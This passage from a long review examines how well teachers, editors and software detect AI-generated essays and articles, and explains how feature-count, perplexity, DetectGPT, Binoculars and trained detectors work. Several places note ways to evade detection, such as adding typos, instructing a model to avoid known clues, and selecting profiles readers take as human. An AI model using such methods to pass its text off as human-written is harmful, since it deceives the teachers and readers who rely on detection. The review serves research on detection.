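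The filter therefore caught near-copies but not paraphrases. "Going abroad shows students how foreigners live" makes much the same point as the two sentences above but shares no words with them. The three trips would pass the filter for the same reason. Liu and colleagues used a matching rule to remove overlapping essays, so the instructors were also unlikely to see two near-identical essays by one model.

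The table shows the share of each model's essays that the filter removed, calculated from the paper's counts, and the instructors' accuracy on the remaining essays.

| Model | Essays generated | Removed as repetitive | Removed as overlapping | Correctly identified by instructors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-babbage-001 | 917 | 26% | 1.9% | 47% |
| text-curie-001 | 654 | 17% | 4.7% | 47% |
| text-davinci-003 | 1,130 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 66% |
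| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1,122 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 63% |

More than a quarter of text-babbage-001's essays consisted largely of near-duplicate sentences, compared with 4 of gpt-3.5-turbo's 1,122. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the two stronger models wrote GRE essays, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

The temperature settings probably made the weaker models look worse. Liu and colleagues generated the TOEFL essays at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, and Dou and colleagues had found that GPT-3 repeated itself more at lower temperatures. But all the models wrote these essays at the same range of temperatures, and gpt-3.5-turbo's essays almost never failed the test.

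GPT-2 XL does not belong in this table. It had no training in following instructions, so Liu and colleagues gave it the opening sentences of human essays to continue, then deleted those openings. They also set its minimum essay length at 50 words, half that of the other models, and removed by hand some texts that were clearly not argumentative essays, including one that switched to Chinese and another that became a table of polling figures. The paper lists none of GPT-2 XL's 4,573 essays as repetitive, but the program rejected 88% of them as too short or overlapping. Because the paper counts each rejected essay under only one heading, those totals may include some repetitive essays.

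Among the four comparable models, instructors most often caught the two whose essays were least repetitive. If repetition had been the main giveaway, they should have caught those two least often. The filter complicates this comparison because it removed the most repetitive essays, and an instructor might well have caught an essay that repeated the same point eight times. When the milder repetition that remained appeared in weak essays, instructors seem to have attributed it to a struggling student.

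### What software found in the same essays

Liu and colleagues also tested detectors, which did far better than the instructors on essays from the same collection. Their own detector, a version of RoBERTa trained on part of the collection, classified 99% of the test essays correctly. GPTZero, a commercial detector, got 97% right, and a detector that Guo and colleagues had trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions got 90% right. ChatGPT was useless as a detector because it answered "machine" almost every time it was asked whether a human or a machine had written an essay.

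A program did not need repetition or examples to score highly. A simpler one reached 95% using only the frequencies of 467 words, most of them function words such as "the" and "because", which carry grammar more than meaning. Another reached 80% from punctuation alone. The essays contained plenty of evidence of their origin that a human reader would be unlikely to look for.

The ready-made detectors did much worse on essays from unfamiliar models. Liu and colleagues put together 500 new machine essays, 100 from each of five models, four of which were not in the original collection.

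| Detector | All 500 essays | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Claude Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa | 97% | 99.7% | 100% | 97% |
| GPTZero | 53% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| Guo and colleagues' detector | 59% | 80% | 15% | 30% |

GPTZero wrongly flagged none of 500 new essays by Chinese learners of English, so all its errors here were failures to detect AI text. These results are for 2023 software, and GPTZero changed versions between the two tests. Still, a school relying on it that year could have caught the students who used ChatGPT's free model and missed most of those who used Claude.

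### How later papers passed the claim on

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim almost word for word in *Survey on Plagiarism Detection in Large Language Models*. They write that machine essays have more similar examples and repetitive expressions, and attribute this to a "quantitative analysis" of human and ChatGPT essays. *ArguGPT* does contain quantitative analyses, but this claim comes from its section headed "Qualitative analysis". That section reports the instructors' impressions of essays by five models, and nobody had checked this one by counting.

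Other surveys are more careful. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) accurately describes Dou and colleagues' work as a set of ten error types to guide readers, and adds no new evidence about repetition. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* and list repetitive text among the common features of machine writing. They cite *ArguGPT* for its findings on vocabulary and sentence structure but rely on other papers for repetition, so their support is independent of that paper. It is also thin, because the passage on repetition is two sentences long and cites three studies, one of them about emoticons.

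Like the instructors, readers in a separate experiment, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, noticed repetition, and they named repetitive wording and repetitive conclusions as clues. None of these surveys includes a count of similar examples.

Pudasaini and colleagues add their own illustration. They asked a person and ChatGPT each to write a paragraph about cows, and they point to the repetition of words in ChatGPT's version. But the person's paragraph mentions cows four times and Nepal three times, while ChatGPT's mentions cows twice and repeats no other noun.

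## How well do people recognise generated text?

The instructors in *ArguGPT* were right about 65% of the time, which is unremarkable. In other experiments, readers have scored from worse than chance to nearly perfect. In one of them, some readers got almost every article right, while others did little better than chance on the same articles.

### Untrained readers before ChatGPT

Ordinary readers could barely tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced the model, found that people correctly identified the source of its news articles 52% of the time. A year later, Clark and colleagues tested 780 American crowd workers on stories, local news and recipes, cutting each passage off at the first sentence break after 100 words. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when GPT-2's text was mixed with human text. With GPT-3, accuracy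 fell to chance, and it dropped most on stories, from 62% to 48%.

The workers also explained their answers. In a sample of 150 explanations, comments about form, such as spelling and tone, outnumbered comments about content by nearly two to one. The reasons often contradicted each other. Some workers took grammar mistakes as a sign of a human writer, while others took them as a sign of a machine.

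Clark and colleagues then tried three quick kinds of training, each with new workers. One group read instructions to look out for repetition and factual mistakes, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. They scored 52%. A second group judged three practice texts first, with the answer and an explanation after each, and scored 55%. A third group practiced on pairs of texts and scored 53%. Only the second group's improvement over untrained workers was statistically significant.

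The first group's result suggests that telling teachers to look for repetition may not help them catch AI text. It isn't conclusive, because the instructions also covered other clues, workers could easily skip the instructions, and a 100-word passage is too short for much repetition.

Practice also made workers more likely to answer "machine". By a rough calculation from the published figures, untrained workers labeled about 36% of GPT-3's passages as machine-written, and about the same share of the human ones. Workers who had practiced on examples labeled 50% of GPT-3's passages and 39% of the human ones as machine-written.

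### Repetition was a clue that readers underused

In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested whether the clues people relied on were reliable. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions from Airbnb, a dating site and a freelancing site, mixed with an equal number generated by GPT-2 or GPT-3. They identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Participants who could earn a bonus for accuracy did not do noticeably better, nor did those who were told after each answer whether it was correct.

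Jakesch and colleagues also had 1,350 other people label which profiles seemed repetitive, nonsensical or ungrammatical. They calculated how each feature changed the odds that AI had written a profile, and the odds that participants thought it had, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that AI wrote it | Odds that readers said AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | +47% | +8% |
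| Nonsensical content | +23% | +11% |
| Grammar problems | −15% | +5% |
| Long words | −22% | +3% |
| Rare word pairs | −33% | +4% |
| Contractions | +13% | −5% |
| Words about family | no clear effect | −9% |

Repetition raised the odds of AI authorship more than any other feature. Participants correctly took it as a sign of AI but gave it far too little weight, and they drew the wrong conclusions from grammar, long words, rare word pairs and contractions. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that a reader who used only repetition and nonsense would have judged only 59% of profiles correctly, though that is still better than the participants did.

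People's mistakes were also consistent enough to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, then used it to select AI-generated profiles likely to pass. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

### Teachers, lecturers and admissions staff

Even teachers, who read many essays, often fail to recognise generated ones. Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, tested whether novice and experienced teachers could tell AI essays from essays by learners of English. According to the summary in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), the novices generally couldn't, whatever the quality of the essays. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weak ones, apparently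 because they didn't realise that AI can imitate weak writing. Both groups were overconfident.

The *ArguGPT* instructors had similarly mistaken GPT-2 XL's weak essays for students' work. Current chatbots can write much better than GPT-2 XL, but they will also write badly on request. An experienced teacher may well be less likely to catch a student who asks for a mediocre essay than one who asks for an excellent one.

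People did no better in more recent studies. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of how well people recognize AI-generated text, images and voices. In one (Šindlerová et al., 2026), 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of 17-year-old students and were right 49.9% of the time. In another (Fiedler and Döpke, 2025), 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German student theses. They recognized 57% of the AI texts but wrongly flagged 36% of the human ones. If one thesis in ten were AI-generated, about 85% of the students those lecturers flagged would be innocent.

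Studies of personal statements for university applications have produced contradictory results. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that seventeen readers for a medical school scored 56%, while Goodman and colleagues (2025) found that two raters for a physical therapy program identified 97% and 99% of the AI-generated statements.

Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably beat chance, and counts only 2 of 24 results on text as clearly above 50%. That count is too pessimistic because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers, ignoring how many texts each one judged. With this method, the range for two raters who are right 98% of the time extends down to about 33%, so their result doesn't count as clearly above chance. The review also leaves out two studies with better results, Milička and colleagues' experiment and *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing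 tasks*.

Ramos does not pool the 30 studies because their designs differ too much. For writing used to judge an author's ability, such as essays, manuscripts and personal statements, average accuracy weighted by the number of readers was 58%. A typical evaluator seems to do a little better than guessing, but not nearly well enough to justify accusing anyone.

### When nobody has mentioned AI

Nearly all of these readers knew that some of the texts were AI-generated. A teacher marking essays is usually thinking about the argument and the grade, and has to become suspicious before judging who wrote them.

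An experiment by Kober and colleagues (2026), which Ramos includes, suggests that a warning can make people much better at recognising AI. Twenty-one women chatted by text with a partner who was either a person or an AI system. Participants who knew that the partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, while those who hadn't been warned did so 52% of the time. The experiment was small, and a conversation gives more chances to test a suspicion than a finished essay does, so the gap may not be the same size when people mark essays.

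In ordinary marking, a teacher can catch only the AI essays that raise suspicion. Suppose a teacher would recognize 60% of AI essays in an announced test, but in ordinary marking wonders about the author of only one AI essay in five. If the teacher is just as accurate on those, the overall share caught is 20% × 60%, or 12%. The real figures could be quite different.

Good writing may not raise suspicion. Ramos notes that evaluators often thought the AI-generated documents were written by humans and were better than the ones humans had actually written. A marker looking for quality would then have a reason to give a high grade and move on.

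Telling readers in advance that some texts are AI-generated probably also inflates the rate of false accusations, because readers who expect many such texts will look for signs of AI in human work. Results from these tests are more useful for predicting what happens once a teacher is suspicious than for estimating how many AI essays go unnoticed in ordinary marking.

### Five readers who were nearly always right

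*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, reports the best results. The researchers took articles from American newspapers and magazines and had models write new ones with the same titles and subtitles. The articles were mostly 600 to 800 words long. Readers judged each one separately, highlighted the clues they had used, and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

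Four of the first five readers rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing. They caught 57% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The other reader, who edited AI-generated text every day, got almost everything right.

Russell and colleagues then looked for more readers like the fifth. They recruited ten native English speakers who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers. Each judged five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong, and those who got at least four right judged the full set of 60. Five people qualified, and four of them reached the required 90%. These four and the fifth original reader became the study's five "experts".

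These five averaged 93% on GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, although one of the paper's tables gives 4.0%. The 93% average is partly a result of selection, because Russell and colleagues accepted as experts only people who scored at least 90% on these articles. The four later rounds used new articles, so they are a fairer test. The averages below are calculated from each expert's results.

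| Source of the AI articles | Caught by an expert, on average | Human articles wrongly flagged, on average | Caught by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (selection round) | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-pro, instructed to avoid detection | 74% | 7% | 100% |

The experts received no feedback on their answers. Russell and colleagues found that the majority verdict of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, a piece by o1-pro about the search for a ninth planet. The majority never mistook a human article for generated text. The commercial detector Pangram did about as well.

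Voting works so well because the group is wrong only when at least three of the five readers are. If each reader missed one AI article in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, the group would miss fewer than one in a hundred. The experts paid attention to different things, which probably made them less likely to miss the same articles.

Individual experts were less dependable. One caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that none of the experts had used, and then none of the 30 generated articles in the last round. This expert had begun to treat informal writing, such as contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", as proof of a human author, and o1-pro wrote that way. Another expert, who relied heavily on words typical of ChatGPT and had never used Claude, wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles in the Claude round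 as generated.

A school that tested its teachers on text from one model and certified the best would run the same risk. The expert who failed on text from o1-pro had an excellent record until then, and in ordinary work nobody would have told them that their accuracy had dropped.

Most schools also couldn't afford a panel of five experts. The experts read 8 to 12 articles an hour, and Russell and colleagues paid them an average of $2.82 per reading, so five readings cost about $14 per article. That might be worthwhile before a serious accusation, but hardly for every essay.

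### What the experts noticed

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' explanations by the kinds of clue they mentioned. An explanation could mention several.

| Kind of clue | Share of explanations | What experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Favorite words such as "crucial", "testament" and "delve" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and lists of exactly three items |
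| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Few or no mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, predictable writing without surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22% | Every speaker sounds formal, and much like the article itself |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

The untrained readers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy or unusual word, while the experts knew which words models overused. The untrained readers also wrongly thought that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, a mistake the experts didn't make. When the experts wrongly flagged a human article as AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "crucial".

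Only one expert noticed that the models kept inventing people with the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. When Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to avoid the known clues, it used a wider range of names. But experts noticed that it gave people titles such as "Dr." much more often than journalists did.

Repetition within a text was sometimes a sign of human writing, contrary to the usual advice that it suggests AI. In the o1-pro round, experts often remarked that human writers use "says" repeatedly, while AI varies it with verbs such as "notes" and "explains". Russell and colleagues don't report a count of these verbs, and the habit may be specific to journalism. It would be of little use in judging an essay that quotes nobody.

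Many of the experts' best clues depended on another kind of repetition, across separate texts. An article that quotes a scientist called Sarah or describes a discovery as "crucial" looks suspicious only to someone who has seen these details in dozens of other AI-generated texts. Most of the *ArguGPT* instructors had no such experience.

### Can people learn to do it?

Using AI often is not enough to make someone good at recognising generated text. One of Russell and colleagues' unsuccessful readers used chatbots every day, though not for writing, and six of the ten experienced users they recruited later failed to qualify. Some of those six may have been fairly good, since the first five articles were deliberately hard. Milička and colleagues found that, among 254 Czech speakers, those who said they used language models often did no better than the others.

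People may recognise generated text better if they are told when they are wrong. Milička and colleagues showed each participant 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. One passage in each pair was the real continuation of a Czech text and the other was GPT-4o's. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the correct answer after every pair. They were right 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.4% for the rest. The group with feedback improved during the experiment, while the other group showed no sign of improvement.

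Feedback also corrected false confidence. Without it, participants made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and more than half of those answers were wrong. One reason was that they tended to assume the more readable passage was the human one, but they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read about 70% of the time.

Repetition would have been a good clue in some pairs. Milička and colleagues asked GPT-4o for at least 5,000 words and set its temperature to 0, the least random setting, which had made older models repeat themselves. In the GPT-4o passage they print as an example, a mushroom expert called Patrik begins four sentences in a row with "I love". Someone who practiced on these passages might do worse on text written under ordinary settings.

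Milička and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), that feedback had not helped Jakesch and colleagues' participants. Milička and colleagues' Czech readers compared pairs of texts, which is easier than judging profiles one at a time, as Jakesch and colleagues' participants did. The models that wrote those profiles had also been trained on tens of thousands of real ones.

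This may also explain why editors did so well in Russell and colleagues' study. They received no feedback during the experiment, but people who edit a chatbot's drafts for a living have already seen many texts they knew were AI-generated. Most other readers see AI text without a label. Teachers, for example, may never learn whether a suspicion was correct. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) suggests that unlabelled exposure doesn't improve detection and may even make AI text seem more human.

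A written briefing can help people recognise generated text if it is specific enough. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Asadi and van der Plas compared 76 introductions to linguistics articles with versions by four models. In the standard account they used, the writer establishes the topic, points out a gap in earlier work, and then presents the new study. Of the human introductions, 28% left out at least one of these parts, while the models nearly always included all three. The models were also more likely to open by saying that the topic was important.

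The student read a guide to this scheme and a summary of how the models' introductions differed from the human ones, then judged 120 introductions and got 90% right. The student misjudged six human introductions and six generated ones, and gave the structure of the argument as a reason for 118 of the 120 decisions, but writing style for only 15. Clark and colleagues' workers had also received written advice, but it was general, while the student's came from a study of the same collection of texts.

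The 90% therefore shows how well a reader can do with good information about a particular model and kind of writing. It is also one person's score, and half of the AI introductions were unusually easy to spot because the model had been given the same scheme to follow. The student caught all 30 of those, but only 24 of the 30 written from an ordinary request.

### Why the results vary so much

Accuracy seems to depend most on the reader. In Russell and colleagues' first round, non-experts judged about 52% of the articles correctly and experts about 95%. Both groups read the same 60 articles, so neither the model nor the articles' length can account for that gap, even allowing for how the experts were chosen.

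Longer texts help only readers who can interpret the extra evidence. In a study by Jain (2026), included in Ramos's review, 20 experienced surgeons read complete research manuscripts of about 2,500 words and identified the author correctly 54% of the time. Their knowledge of surgery apparently did little to help them recognise a language model's writing. Very short texts may be hard for everyone to judge, though, and none of the experts were tested on passages as short as the profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments.

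Generated text can be harder to recognise when it comes from a newer model, as Clark and colleagues found when they moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and Russell and colleagues when they moved from GPT-4o to o1-pro. It also matters how people use the model. Russell and colleagues mostly used ordinary prompts for an article, which produce the default style their experts knew. Text shows less of that style when the model has trained on thousands of dating profiles or is continuing a person's own writing.

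The form of the question makes a smaller difference. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Milička and colleagues used texts from social media and blogs. They report that participants did only slightly better than chance and were more accurate with pairs than with single texts. Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted accuracy, but time spent online did not.

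Large experiments published in 2026 still find that the general public can't reliably recognise generated text. For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. Participants couldn't reliably tell human writing from the output of any of the six models tested, some small enough to run on a personal computer. People who said they knew more about the subject were more accurate.

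Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy fell after about 30 texts in a row, which would matter to a teacher marking a class set of essays. But their participants judged only about two texts each on average, so few can have reached 30, and the finding needs a larger test.

The truth of a text may also affect how human it seems. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of AI-generated fake news but only 44.6% of accurate AI-generated text. The paper describes the second figure as below chance, but that comparison is incomplete without knowing how often the same people mistook human text for AI text. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that some readers took falsehoods as a sign of AI. If so, accurate AI-generated essays would be harder for them to recognise.

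There is little evidence on the newest models. The models in *Interrupting the Chain* include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which were already old by 2026. The student who judged research introductions was tested on a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody has repeated Russell and colleagues' test on it with a panel of experienced editors. The experts in Russell and colleagues' test had learned the writing patterns of the models they worked with, and the results of the expert who did worst on o1-pro show how quickly that knowledge can go out of date.

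## How do automatic detectors work?

The best human readers relied on habits of wording that they had learned to recognize by using the models. Software relies on such habits too. Its makers can choose features to count, measure how predictable a text is, train a neural network on labeled examples, or ask a general-purpose model such as Claude whether a text is AI-generated. Repetition can affect the results of any of these detectors, even if their makers never mention it.

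### Counting words and phrases

The simplest detectors turn each text into a list of numbers, such as how often it contains "because", how many commas it has and how long its sentences are. A classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the text as AI-generated if the total passes a threshold. The weights come from fitting the classifier to texts known to be written by people or by AI.

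Suppose "moreover" has a weight of 2, a spelling mistake has a weight of −3, and the threshold is 2. An essay with three uses of "moreover" and one spelling mistake scores (3 × 2) − 3 = 3, so the detector flags it. With one more spelling mistake, it would score 0 and pass.

The verdict is easy to explain because a teacher can see which counts produced it. Crothers and colleagues give this as a reason to keep using such detectors, which they say may also hold up better against attacks designed to fool neural networks. But a student who sees the explanation could get past the detector above by adding a typo.

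A detector's weights fit the models and subjects in its training texts, so a feature can mislead it when the text comes from a new model. In *M4* (2023), a collection of human and machine text, people used more different words than ChatGPT in Wikipedia articles (144,523 versus 45,275), but fewer than an open model called Dolly v2 in peer reviews (24,317 versus 29,851). These totals also grow with the amount of text, so a detector has to adjust for length.

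### Phrases that recur across a collection

The most direct use of repetition comes from Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. They assumed that someone has a large collection of unlabeled documents and suspects that a machine wrote many of them. Their program works as follows:

1. Find every string of at least 20 characters that occurs at least three times in the collection. Ignore any that is part of a longer repeated string.
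2. Pick 20 of these strings at random and provisionally label the documents that contain them as machine-written.
3. Pick an equal number of documents to serve as human examples, either from a separate set of known human texts or at random from the collection.
4. Train a small neural network to tell the two groups apart.
5. Repeat with other random strings, then rank all the documents by how many of the networks called them machine-written.

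Gallé and colleagues tried this on passages of up to 300 characters. Half came from popular books on Project Gutenberg, and half were GPT-2's continuations of paragraphs from the same books. Repeated strings such as "I could hardly tell what" and "for long periods of time" look quite ordinary.

A single repeat was weak evidence that a document was machine-written. When the machine text came from the largest version of GPT-2 in the study, with top-p sampling, 58% of the documents containing a repeat were machine-written, compared with half of the whole collection. The networks did much better because they could learn other patterns from the provisionally labeled documents. When the program had some known human texts to learn from, over 80% of its 5,000 top-ranked documents were machine-written.

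No document contained more than one of the repeated strings, so the program was using similarity across texts rather than the repetition within a paragraph that Dou and colleagues' workers marked. The experts also used similarity across texts when they noticed the name Sarah recurring.

A teacher with one essay can't use this method, and a class set of 30 is probably too small. Students answering the same question also borrow phrases from the question, so honest work would contain repeats too. The program looks for exact matches, so it would miss an argument that recurs in different words. It also can't show why a particular document ranks where it does. In one test, its top 25 included passages from *Moby-Dick* and the *Odyssey*, and Gallé and colleagues could see nothing in the individual texts that revealed their origin.

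Exact repeats within a document are not a reliable sign of AI writing either. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a scan of 1,882 Russian documents for repeated sentences. In one human-written text designed to rank well in search engines, repeated sentences made up 21% of the total, and the repetition was genuine. In a news article, the repetition was a defect in the data. A detector that counted repeats would treat both as evidence of AI.

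### Measuring how predictable a text is

Other detectors need no labeled examples to produce a score, only a language model that can report the probability of each token. They rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to that model. To calculate it, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, divide 1 by the result, and take the *N*th root, where *N* is the number of tokens:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

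The table does this for "She poured the tea", with invented probabilities. The last column shows what might happen if the sentence were repeated immediately.

| Token | Probability the first time | Probability the second time |
|---|---|---|
| She | 10% | 30% |
| poured | 2% | 50% |
| the | 50% | 90% |
| tea | 60% | 90% |
| All four multiplied | 0.0006 | 0.1215 |
| Perplexity | 6.4 | 1.7 |

A perplexity of 6.4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.4 equally likely tokens. If the sentence had ended in "gravel", which the model gave a 10% probability, its perplexity would have been exactly 10. The simplest test flags texts with low perplexity as AI-generated, since a model tends to pick tokens that it rates as probable.

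The second copy of the sentence is much easier to predict because the model has just processed the first. The eight tokens together have a perplexity of 3.3, about half that of the sentence on its own. A text that repeats its phrases therefore scores as more machine-like, even though the formula has no term for repetition. The same is true for a student who writes "the advantages of public transport" in every paragraph. A paraphrase would lower the perplexity less, because the model has to predict new words.

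A program can show users where its score comes from. *GLTR* (2019) colors each word by how high it ranked among the model's predictions, with green for the most predictable, followed by yellow, red and purple. A sample from GPT-2 came out mostly green and yellow, with no purple. The colors don't prove who wrote the text, though, because common idioms are predictable no matter who uses them.

### Correcting for the subject and the style

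Low perplexity is a crude test because some human writing is very predictable. A lab report may follow a fixed form, for example. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed comparing each text with slightly altered versions of itself:

score = log-probability of the text − average log-probability of the altered versions

A sentence's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its words' probabilities multiplied together, which for "She poured the tea" is −7.4. Suppose the log-probability is −9.2 for "She poured some tea", −8.3 for "She made the tea" and −8.0 for "He poured the tea". These three variants average −8.5. The DetectGPT score is the original's log-probability minus that average, or 1.1. Suppose a person wrote "She slopped the tea", at −11.0. Changing "slopped" to "spilled" raises the log-probability to −9.5, while changing "the" to "some" lowers it to −12.5.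 The variants average −11.0, so the score is 0.

A model's text is already made up of probable words, so most changes make it less probable. People don't choose words by the model's probabilities, so changes to their text can make it more or less probable. Because the altered versions keep the subject and most of the wording, comparing them with the original cancels out much of what makes a text generally easy or hard to predict.

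Mitchell and colleagues had another model, T5, replace random pairs of words until it had changed about 15% of the text. They made 100 altered versions of each text this way, then divided the score by the spread of those versions' log-probabilities. On news articles, a generated text scored higher than a human one 97% of the time, compared with 83% for plain log-probability. On stories the gain was smaller, from 95% to 97%.

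Repetition probably also raises this score. If a phrase appears twice and T5 changes one copy, the two no longer match, and the probability of the altered text drops sharply.

DetectGPT works best with probabilities from the model that may have written the text, but ChatGPT did not provide them. Another model's probabilities can be used instead, with some loss of accuracy. The method is also slow because it has to create and score all the altered versions of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids rewriting the text by comparing each token with the alternatives the model might have chosen at that point.

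Perplexity-based detectors can still mistake famous human-written texts for AI output. A model that has memorized the Declaration of Independence assigns the original a far higher probability than any altered version, so the text looks machine-written. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, cite the Declaration as a text that defeats these methods, including DetectGPT.

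Binoculars, a test from 2024, corrects instead for strange requests, which can give even machine-written text high perplexity. It divides the surprise of the actual tokens by the surprise expected at those points in the text. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, about 0.5 for "tea" and 2.3 for "gravel". To get the expected figure, the program takes a second model's predictions for the next token and calculates their average surprise under the first model's probabilities. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

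| Invented example | Average surprise | Expected surprise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated story about an octopus who sells insurance | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.83 |
| Student's essay about school uniforms | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.09 |

The octopus story has a perplexity of about 20 and the student's essay about 11, so a plain perplexity test would be more likely to label the essay AI-generated. Binoculars classifies both correctly because the story is less surprising than expected for such an odd subject. Repetition should affect Binoculars less than plain perplexity, because both models can predict a repeated phrase, which lowers both the numerator and the denominator of its ratio.

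These corrections work better for some kinds of writing than others. In *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars on text by models from 2023 and 2024. Given a generated text and a human one, it rated the generated text as more machine-like almost every time for essays, but only 78% of the time for Yelp reviews and 70% for computer code. On a separate collection of rewritten text, it did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

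Hao and colleagues' own detector has a language model write a title for the text, then measures how much easier the text is to predict once the model has seen the title. They reasoned that a generated text often expands a short instruction, and that this is still true after the text is reworded. A small classifier trained on labeled texts uses the measurements to judge whether the text is AI-generated. The detector scored 94% on the rewritten collection.

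### Training a neural network

A trained detector learns its own features from labeled texts. Developers often start with a network such as RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language, and train it further on the new task, a step called fine-tuning. The network converts a text into a long list of numbers, and a final layer, the classifier head, turns that list into a verdict. When the verdict is wrong, training adjusts the network's parameters slightly.

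If all the human examples were recipes and all the AI examples were about politics, the network could get a perfect score by recognizing recipes. To prevent this, Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram, paired human documents with AI-written "synthetic mirrors" on the same topics. For their test set, for example, they asked a model to suggest a title for a human essay and then write an essay with that title. They also removed emojis and unusual characters from the test texts so that no detector could rely on formatting.

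They had about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier to keep out AI text. Generating a mirror for each would have cost too much, and adding more random examples had stopped improving the network because most were too easy. So they trained a first version on part of the collection and ran it over the rest to find human documents that it wrongly flagged as AI. They added these and their mirrors to the training set and trained the network again. Without the mirrors, the network might have learned that any text on a subject that had caused false alarms was human.

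To test the detector on an unfamiliar kind of writing, Emi and Spero left all email out of its training set and then ran it on emails from Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them as AI-generated. After training on most of the Enron emails, it made no mistakes on 1,000 that they had held back. They also tried seven open models whose text had not been in the training set, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of each model's output. But these models may not have been so unfamiliar, since one of them, Vicuna, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

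Other evidence suggests that detectors still struggle with unfamiliar material. Thorat (2026) notes in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* that trained detectors do well on texts like their training examples but worse on others, which suggests that they learn quirks of particular datasets. A network could learn to rely on the defects in the Russian documents, for example. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram 3.3.2 classified 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences as fully human, but only 27% in the social sciences. The share it missed also depended strongly on which version of a model rewrote the abstracts.

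Detectors can also miss AI-generated text in languages other than English. On one set of such texts, an open detector caught 36% and Pangram 4 caught 71%, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

Trained detectors need retraining as new models appear. Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 in May 2026, partly to catch more text from Claude 4.7 and from GPT-5.4 and later models. Pangram acknowledged that the older version had also tended to label the ends of long AI documents as human.

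Trained detectors usually give little explanation for their scores. *Vanguard*, an open detector made by fine-tuning the ModernBERT-large network, outputs a single number between 0 and 1, and by default anything above 0.5 counts as AI. Even the makers of detectors don't know exactly what their networks respond to. In June 2026 Pangram published an attempt to find out by extracting 5,120 numbers per document from every second layer of its network. The network may well respond to repetition, but a student accused of using AI couldn't tell from the score whether repetition was the reason.

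### How Pangram labels AI-assisted text

Labeling an essay either "human" or "AI" makes little sense if a student wrote it and a chatbot polished it. To train a detector for such cases, Pangram had three commercial models edit human texts, using 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". It also generated a full AI version of each text. Pangram then compared each edited text with its original to measure how much had changed, and gave it a score from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI). It trained a neural network to predict that score from the edited text alone, because in practice a detector doesn't have the original.

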